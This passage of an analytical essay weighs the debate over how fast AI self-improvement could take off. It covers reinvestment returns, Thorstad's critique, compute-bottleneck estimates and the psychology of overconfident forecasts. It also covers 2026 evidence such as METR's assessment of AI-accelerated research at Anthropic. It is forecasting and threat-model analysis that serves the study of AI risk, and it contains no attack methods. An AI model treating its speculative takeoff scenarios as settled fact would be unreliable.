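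Yudkowsky tried to supply the terms of a proper model. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement an AI gets by using its gains to improve itself. He illustrated this with *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

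Yudkowsky says that he does not mean this as an argument by analogy. The physicist Enrico Fermi could run the reactor safely because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate *k*, whereas nobody understood AI research that well. Yudkowsky then matched three values of *k* to three positions in the debate:

| *k* for AI | Main argument | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain | Self-improvement fizzles |
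| Slightly above 1 | The world economy, full of intelligent people reinvesting their gains, has grown roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually |
| Far above 1 | Human evolution did not hit steeply rising difficulty | An AI improves itself very quickly |

Each argument draws on a different kind of evidence, and none measures *k*. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its own curve for the returns and state which historical observations would contradict it. The returns parameter *r* now serves much the same purpose as *k*, and economists have estimated it, so Sandberg's complaint is partly out of date. But the estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the models remain crude. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts essentially instant progress with enough researchers.

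Even someone certain that *r* is above 1 should not be certain of a fast takeoff. In the earlier example, where the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months, the time until growth becomes infinite depends heavily on how far above 1 it is:

| *r* | Time until growth becomes infinite in the model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months |
| 1.5 | 19 months |
| 1.1 | 5.5 years |
| 1.01 | 49 years |

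*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a related result for a model in which ideas arrive at random. Suppose a forecaster knows that an explosion will happen but thinks the feedback could have any strength down to the minimum needed for one. When the wait is long, doubling it only halves the chance that the explosion is still to come. The relative uncertainty about timing also does not vanish as the explosion gets closer.

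#### Thorstad and his critics

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of the two well-known defences he examines is the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not invent the computer.

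The other defence is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which models the speed of AI improvement as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort grows in step with the AI's intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He bases this assumption on the regular doubling of computer power under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, because keeping chips on schedule took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

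These criticisms are strong, but the figure of 18 should be compared with the growth in chip capacity. Capacity doubled about every two years, or some 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is roughly five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. If better chips had also done the research, the simple model would have an *r* of about 5, and progress would have accelerated steeply. So Thorstad is right that Bostrom misread the history, but the corrected history still allows accelerating growth in hardware. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, and chip factories also needed more and more money.

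Thorstad argues separately that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He cites research in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains on measures such as chess and Go ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, since each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Progress in the same games can therefore look linear or exponential, depending on the scale.

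Thorstad is also more confident than his arguments allow. He concludes that nobody should now place "substantial confidence" in the hypothesis, which follows if its defenders have failed to support it. But he also writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", and bad arguments for a claim do not make it false. He would reply that the claim is extraordinary, so it starts with a low probability and needs extraordinary evidence.

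In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), a reply to critics such as Thorstad, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. A talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are "highly improbable" but defends the possibility of rapid changes that matter for safety. If two people mean different versions, one can be sure that "the singularity" will not happen and the other that it might, without contradicting each other.

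Readers of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper raised other objections. One pointed out that standard economic models can produce accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find. A defender of the paper answered that it presents diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle. Another reader argued that bottlenecks had not stopped AI from becoming superhuman at chess and Go, and asked what evidence, short of an actual intelligence explosion, would convince Thorstad.

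#### A bottleneck without a size

An old LessWrong page, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, lists objections with short replies, and few of the objections or replies include a number. One reply is only "Not true." Another responds to the objection that machine intelligence has hard limits by saying that the limits "easily allow" enough intelligence to transform the solar system.

The slow view often has this fault when it appeals to computing power. Economists use a number, ρ (rho), to describe how well one input can replace another. At 1, researchers could replace compute perfectly. If ρ is below 0 and compute is fixed, even unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers can speed up progress only to a certain ceiling. If labour and compute matter equally today, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ):

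| ρ | Most that unlimited researchers could speed up progress |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) works through the case of a substitution parameter of −0.2 and quotes Epoch AI's admission that it knew of "no good estimate" of how strongly compute limits progress. Without such an estimate, "compute will be a bottleneck" is compatible with a wide range of speeds. At −0.2, progress could still be up to 32 times as fast as before, fitting 32 years of progress at the old pace into a single year.

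In the discussion under Davidson's post, a commenter objected that the compute available for experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, while human research effort had grown far less. If the two were poor substitutes, the commenter argued, one of them should have become a hard limit by now. Davidson said this moved him further towards thinking that ρ is above −0.2, which would raise the ceiling, though the exchange did not settle the value. He added that the objection is weaker if what counts is the number of experiments close in size to a leading model, because that number has grown far less than total compute.

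Some predictions from people who expect a slow takeoff are as definite as any from people who expect a fast one. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicted that in a few years AI would be far more reliable but would not be "so intelligent that they cause seismic shifts" in particular fields. But by late 2026 Patel was describing AI's effect on mathematics as an avalanche.

### Where might the confidence come from?

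Psychologists have several explanations for confidence that exceeds the evidence, but they established most of them by studying other topics. Researchers have tested some of these explanations on views about AI, but only views about when it will arrive or whether it will cause extinction, not about takeoff speed.

#### A picture that makes the answer obvious

A comment thread about *Rebooting the singularity* shows how an imagined example can take the place of an argument. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine making copies of Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Hiring more people eventually means hiring worse ones, but every copy would be as good as Ava and could learn new skills. Kirk-Giannini was therefore confident that doubling computing power would roughly double research effort.

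A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with the same blind spots everywhere. The critic thought Kirk-Giannini was assuming that AI would stop behaving like today's language models and start behaving like a "little guy in the computer".

The choice of picture can reverse the forecast. Suppose *r* is 1.5. If doubling the number of AI researchers doubles their research effort, each doubling of efficiency takes about 20 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If it raises their effort by only 41 percent, each doubling of efficiency takes about 12 percent longer than the last, and progress slows down. Two people who accept the same estimate of *r* can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and each can find their own obvious. The four pictures from Georgetown could divide people in the same way.

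Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) offers some evidence that relying on one big idea makes forecasters worse. Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Those who explained events with a single theory did worse than those who combined many, and did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty. Nobody has sorted takeoff forecasters this way.

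#### Overrating one's grasp of mechanisms

People also tend to think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations and rated themselves again, usually lower. The drop was much smaller for facts such as capital cities, which suggests that people are especially prone to overrate their knowledge of mechanisms.

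Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion at work, so the effect could be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as something "everyone vaguely knows about" but few people truly understand, even though many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on it. Nobody seems to have repeated Rozenblit and Keil's experiment with takeoff. An organiser could do so in half an hour by asking participants to write down how AI gets from the fifth doubling of its efficiency to the sixth, including who chooses the experiments and what computers they run on.

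Writing the explanation might not change anyone's forecast. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had to explain how a policy works became more moderate about it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with larger samples. Their participants also admitted that they understood less than they had thought, but they held their positions just as firmly.

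#### Talking to people who agree

Discussion among people who already lean one way often pushes them further in that direction. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, and put them in small groups with others from their own city. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, the liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative ones more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike.

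Something similar could happen between workshops, in the companies, forums and research groups where participants spend most of their time. If five colleagues each know three arguments for a fast takeoff and one against, and all the arguments are different, everyone can leave a conversation knowing fifteen for and five against. The ratio is still three to one, but fifteen arguments may feel much more conclusive than three.

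The nearest test on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, does not show this effect. Estimates of extinction risk barely moved, even though specialists and superforecasters first worked separately from each other. Writing down probabilities and competing for accuracy prizes may have restrained the participants, and people chatting with colleagues do neither.

#### No answers to learn from

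Takeoff forecasters cannot check whether the events they call 90 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time. Even in Tetlock's 2005 study, where experts forecast events that resolved within years, events they considered impossible or nearly so happened about 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they considered nearly certain did not happen.

The closest evidence for AI comes from predictions of when it will reach human level. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, analysed 95 predicted dates going back to 1950. More than a third of the predictors put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Some of the later predictions may still turn out about right, but the pattern suggests that experts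 had not learned to predict AI's arrival from decades of work on it, and they have had even less opportunity to learn about takeoff.

#### Having a position to defend

A person who has published a forecast has something to lose by changing it, and audiences may prefer speakers who sound certain. Tetlock found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. When their forecasts failed, experts often said they had been almost right, or wrong only about the timing.

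Concern for reputation may explain some of the behaviour of well-known figures in the takeoff debate, but it is hard to tell someone protecting a reputation from someone who still believes the argument. Erdil and Davidson are counterexamples, since Erdil now expects full automation sooner than he used to and Davidson publicly revised a view during a comment thread. A workshop could test for the effect by collecting each estimate twice, once under the participant's name and once anonymously.

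### When is confidence justified?

People sometimes know things they can't explain, as when an experienced researcher senses that an experiment will fail. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that such intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the person has had long practice with feedback. Researchers at AI companies meet both conditions when they judge whether a new model will save them time next month, but nobody has had practice judging what happens after full automation.

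Internal results that a company employee cannot share at a workshop could justify their confidence that AI greatly speeds up research. But those results provide little evidence about whether the speed-up will compound unless they show how it changes as AI takes over more of the work.

Many weak arguments can also add up to a strong case. Suppose somebody starts with a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff and finds five arguments, each based on evidence that is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. If the arguments are independent, they raise the probability to 89 percent. If all five depend on the same scenario of copied researchers, they may count as only one, and the probability rises to just 33 percent. Showing that each argument is inconclusive on its own doesn't refute the case if the arguments are independent, but the speaker has to show that they are.

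What people learn from long study can also be hard to summarize in a meeting. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is about 90 pages long, and a five-minute version would sound like the short evolutionary argument he calls oversimplified. A listener who hears a weak argument may have heard a poor summary of a better one. But people on the other side of the debate have often studied the subject just as long.

Finally, participants as a whole may be less confident than accounts of the meetings suggest. If six people in a workshop of 30 are very sure of themselves and speak five times each, while the other 24 speak once, the confident six make more than half of the remarks, and probably the ones people remember. Sandberg's impression of Oxford could have come from a meeting like this. Even Erdil and Kokotajlo, two of the best-known opponents, gave Patel less extreme odds than their reputations suggest.

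### What can a listener ask?

A listener can start by asking for a number. If a participant says compute will prevent an explosion, the listener can ask how much faster research would go with unlimited AI researchers and today's computers. An answer of "ten times at most" would still mean a decade of progress in a year, so the participant may expect something closer to a fast takeoff than the objection suggested. If a participant on the fast side says *r* is above 1, the listener can ask how far above, since 1.1 and 2 give very different takeoffs.

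It also helps to find the step that the forecast depends on most. For each step in the argument, the listener can ask what the speaker would forecast if that step were wrong. Someone who gives a fast takeoff an 80 percent chance might stay at 80 if AI never designed a better chip, but drop to 20 if copies of an AI researcher were much less useful than new human colleagues. The group can then spend its time on how useful the copies would be. If no single step changes the forecast, the speaker either has several independent arguments or is relying on something they have not mentioned.

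The most revealing questions may be what observation would count against a participant's view, how likely that observation is, and how far it would lower their estimate. Their current estimate should equal the average of their estimates with and without the observation, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a participant puts a fast takeoff at 90 percent and gives a 30 percent chance to a result that would lower the estimate to 50 percent. Their estimate without that result would then have to be 107 percent, which is impossible. The participant must either lower the 90 percent or admit that the result is less likely, or would matter less, than they said.

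## What evidence could decide between the views, and has it arrived?

An observation can decide between the fast and slow views only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Both camps expected most of what researchers have measured since the Georgetown workshop, so those results cannot settle the disagreement. The main exception is METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably largely because of AI. This surprised even some people who expect a fast takeoff, but it does not show whether the speed-up compounds.

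### Telling evidence from expected news

Suppose someone gives the fast view a 10 percent chance and then learns that AI has taken over most of the coding at leading companies. If this was 95 percent likely on the fast view and 90 percent likely on the slow view, their estimate should rise only to about 10.5 percent. An observation eight times as likely on the fast view as on the slow view would raise it to about 47 percent.

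These figures come from turning 10 percent into odds of 1 to 9 and multiplying the 1 by the ratio of the two probabilities. For the news about coding, the ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so the odds barely change. With a ratio of eight, the odds become 8 to 9. About 38 independent pieces of news like the coding one would be needed to move the person as far.

An event that both camps thought improbable can still favor one view over the other, because only the ratio of the probabilities they gave it matters. If the fast camp had given it a 4 percent chance and the slow camp 0.5 percent, the ratio would again be eight.

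The ratio also depends on why a person expects a slow takeoff. If AI began to plan whole research programmes, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical argument from Amdahl's law, but almost none against the view that progress will fizzle out even with full automation.

### Sorting the workshop's indicators

Toner and colleagues published 14 indicators from the workshop. They marked six as especially valuable and six as especially easy to collect, and three of them got both marks. They did not sort the indicators by how well they separate the two views, but applying the test above gives roughly this order:

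| Separates the views | Indicators | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly | Benchmarks of software and hardware engineering; benchmarks of running experiments; long tasks; researchers' impressions; hiring and layoffs; the gap between internal and released models | Both camps expect most of these to change as AI improves |
| Moderately | "Messy" tasks; learning new skills on the fly; benchmarks of generating ideas; benchmarks of strategy and leadership; size and sophistication of delegated tasks; division of research spending; new kinds of work for people | They bear on whether AI can do all of the research, but not on whether progress then compounds |
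| Strongly | The measured pace of AI progress | The camps expect different trends as automation increases |

The three indicators with both marks are long tasks, researchers' impressions and the pace of progress, so two of the workshop's favourites do little to settle the dispute. Those two may still be useful for tracking how far automation has gone.

Messy tasks have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or lack an easy test of success. If AI mastered them, sceptics would lose one of their main reasons to think that people will remain essential. The share of a company's limited computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI could also be informative. It shows how far managers trust AI's judgment, and is probably better evidence of that than what they say in interviews.

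Toner and colleagues arrange the benchmarks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to setting a research strategy. They suggest measuring how fast AI moves up these levels, since there may be little sign of progress at the top until shortly before full automation. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Fast progress through the levels would suggest that full automation is near, but it would be little evidence of how fast AI would improve afterwards.

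The pace of progress is the best indicator, but it can rise for many reasons. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and not to automated research. Even an acceleration caused by AI fits both views if it happens only once. Deciding between them would require seeing whether the pace keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work.

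### Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

One way to predict that trend is to measure how far additional research labour can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by shifting strongly towards computing power, then labour and computing power can probably replace each other easily.

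Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing. Above 1, more labour can make up for scarce computing power. Below 1, the shortage eventually holds research back. They estimated it in two ways:

- Counting all research computing power alike, they got 2.58, which leaves room for an explosion on fixed hardware.
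- Counting experiments close in size to a leading model, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because leading models kept growing. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but the cost of an experiment near the size of the leading model rose faster than wages.

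Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments stayed constant, which especially undermines the estimate of −0.10. If the model behind the estimate of 2.58 were right, adding the size of leading AI models to it should not have changed the result, but the estimate fell to about zero.

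More data of the same kind may not help much, because wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together. Ho and Whitfill argue in their post for Epoch AI that the debate needs experiments. A company could, for example, pick research teams at random and give some of them ten times as much AI labour but no more computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power start out equally important, the possible results are far apart:

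| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from ten times the labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 0 | none |

Even a rough experiment could distinguish 4.6 from 1.8, but a trial of a few months could not show how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues also list other possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed to train models and run the AI researchers.

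### What researchers have measured since the workshop

#### Code

The figures for code output have grown the most, but they are the least useful for deciding between the views. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Infobae's account of the company's October securities filing, the figure was over 45 times by the third quarter, and Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

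In July, METR (2026) estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. All the models METR tried gave a gain of more than 2 times, assuming a line of code was still worth as much as before. For a 45-fold increase, the same formula gives a gain of about 6.7 times, but it is harder to believe that a line of code keeps its value when output grows more than fivefold in one quarter.

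#### Surveys and trials

Researchers' impressions have proved hard to use as evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report. METR judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, as well as earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

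Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* names in advance an observation that would change its author's mind, which is rare in this debate. It asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people spent on it.

Controlled trials have run into a different problem, which is that as AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that the follow-up to its earlier trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, probably gives only a lower limit on AI's benefit. The follow-up was missing many tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest users of AI as well. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some people from taking part.

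#### Long tasks

Tests of long tasks are running out of difficult problems. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. The apparent acceleration in scores on the test could therefore be a statistical artefact.

The length of task AI can handle also depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle programming tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle in METR's test if the results are easy and cheap to check. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it manages only tasks a third to half as long as in METR's test, so the gap between the two kinds of work is 40 to 60 times.

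Sceptics can cite this gap as support for their claim that AI is automating an unusually easy kind of task. The post's author had expected easy checking to make only about a fourfold difference, and took the result as a reason to expect faster progress in 2026.

#### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic estimates that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Chan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's September report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days.

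Figures like these can distinguish the fast view from the view that people will keep doing most of the work, but they cannot yet rule out a fizzle, or automation stalling at, say, 80 percent of the work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the most informative indicator. From August to October, a small team reviewed Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

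METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from other laboratories. Most of the evidence concerns well-specified tasks, so messier work may not have accelerated as much. Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest gains look larger.

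Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that somebody looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The gap between internal and released models may not decide between the views by itself, but it limits what anyone can learn from released models.

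Anthropic had at least defined dramatic acceleration in advance. Its safety policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing for a public share offering, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

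METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. So even with a threshold set in advance, people could disagree about when a company had reached it.

### How far should METR's finding move someone?

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent even in the project's most aggressive model.

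Suppose the result METR reported had a 4 percent chance of occurring on the fast view and a 0.5 percent chance on the slow view. Someone who had given the fast view a 10 percent probability should then raise it to about 47 percent. If there was also a 2 percent chance, on either view, that measurement errors would produce the same report, the chances become 6 and 2.5 percent, and the estimate rises only to about 21 percent. Someone whose slow view had always allowed for a large but temporary speed-up might have given the result a 4 percent chance on that view too, and would then have no reason to change their estimate.

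Cotra's analysis shows why the finding leaves so much open. It estimates how much more research labour is needed to double the pace of progress:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the experiments stay the same, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
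3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the increase needed may be around 10 times.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the gain at about 12 times, which fits the estimate that AI makes all research labour ten times as productive. But if AI led 26 percent of the work and did it instantly, the other 74 percent would still have to go 7.4 times as fast to reach a tenfold gain. That is a large speedup for work that people still lead, so either AI also helps greatly with that work or the tenfold estimate is too high.

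People who expect a fast takeoff can see a tenfold gain as the start of a feedback loop. Cotra says a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A sceptic can reply that ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. By Cotra's own account, AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to hold the pace at double.

The finding counts against the strongest claims about how much computing power limits research. In the earlier example, where labour and computing power are equally important, an elasticity of 0.5 means that unlimited labour could at most double the pace of research on algorithms. Cotra's calculation requires a gain of 2 to 3 times, which is at or beyond that limit. The claims could still be true if Anthropic also gave much more computing power to experiments, or if AI helped researchers learn more from small ones.

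### Four readings of the same year

Chan and colleagues, writing in September before METR's assessment appeared, read the trend in automation as a reason for governments to prepare urgently. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity and cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that Chan and colleagues accept that limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent many of their scenarios. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, so its warning is not a separate assessment.

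Lifland and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

On the other side, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI is helping to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and argues that AI's output, however impressive the figures, brings sharply diminishing returns. He also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's finding more than a month later undermines that claim, though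 it does not directly test his estimate of the loop's strength.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" on 10 November, the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They call AI transformative and take automated AI research seriously, but do not assume it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Much of this is about effects outside the laboratories, so it could be true even if AI improved very quickly inside them.

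The chasm matters more for takeoff if AI research itself is largely open-ended. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research has many checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A critic objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI cannot cheat, which requires data and practice environments.

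Patel replied by citing a study he had commissioned, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did, and most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI systems doing research might be able to do it too. The study does not show that AI can choose good measures for itself.

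### Who changed their mind, and about what?

The clearest changes are in dates of arrival:

- **The AI Futures Project.** In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, from AI Futures Project in August, barely changed the dates. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 likely, and cited METR's report as the biggest single reason.
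- **Erdil and Patel.** Both now expect powerful AI sooner than they used to, though neither change was a response to METR's report alone.

An earlier date does not imply a faster takeoff. One of the simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues assumes no further acceleration and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, so a person who doubts that automated research compounds could consistently accept that date. The group had also expected a fast takeoff since *AI 2027*, so its view of what happens after automation has not clearly changed. They looked for why their earlier model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion, which makes it hard to say what the surprise implies about later progress.

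Patel comes closest to changing his view about speed. He had argued for a year and a half that AI's weaknesses at learning limit its usefulness, and he still thinks so. But he now expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Others changed their view of how much AI already helps. Greenblatt, who took part in the Georgetown workshop, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because company insiders had been saying similar things and, six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

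The Georgetown prediction that both camps could fit new evidence into their existing views has therefore held only in part. Evidence did change minds about how much AI speeds up research today and when full automation will arrive. But published statements about whether the speed-up will compound look much as Toner and colleagues predicted. The fast camp sees an explosion beginning, while sceptics accept more automation and point to diminishing returns, open-ended tasks or slow institutions.

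This may partly reflect who had written down numbers. The AI Futures Project had published a probability for a 1.7-fold speed-up, so everyone could see that its model had failed. A sceptic who has predicted only that bottlenecks will appear eventually can't be shown to be wrong in the same way. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is easier to test, and he says that better data could prove him wrong.

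A second assessment of Anthropic in late 2027 could be much more informative than the first. Suppose it found that AI was doing most of the research and progress was four times as fast as before. If that result was 40 percent likely on the fast view and 5 percent likely on the slow view, someone who gave the fast view a 10 percent chance should raise it to 47 percent. Suppose instead that AI was doing most of the research but progress was only twice as fast. If that was 5 percent likely on the fast view and 40 percent likely on the slow view, someone who gave the fast view even odds should lower it to 11 percent. But the assessment may come too late, since Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably have arrived by then.
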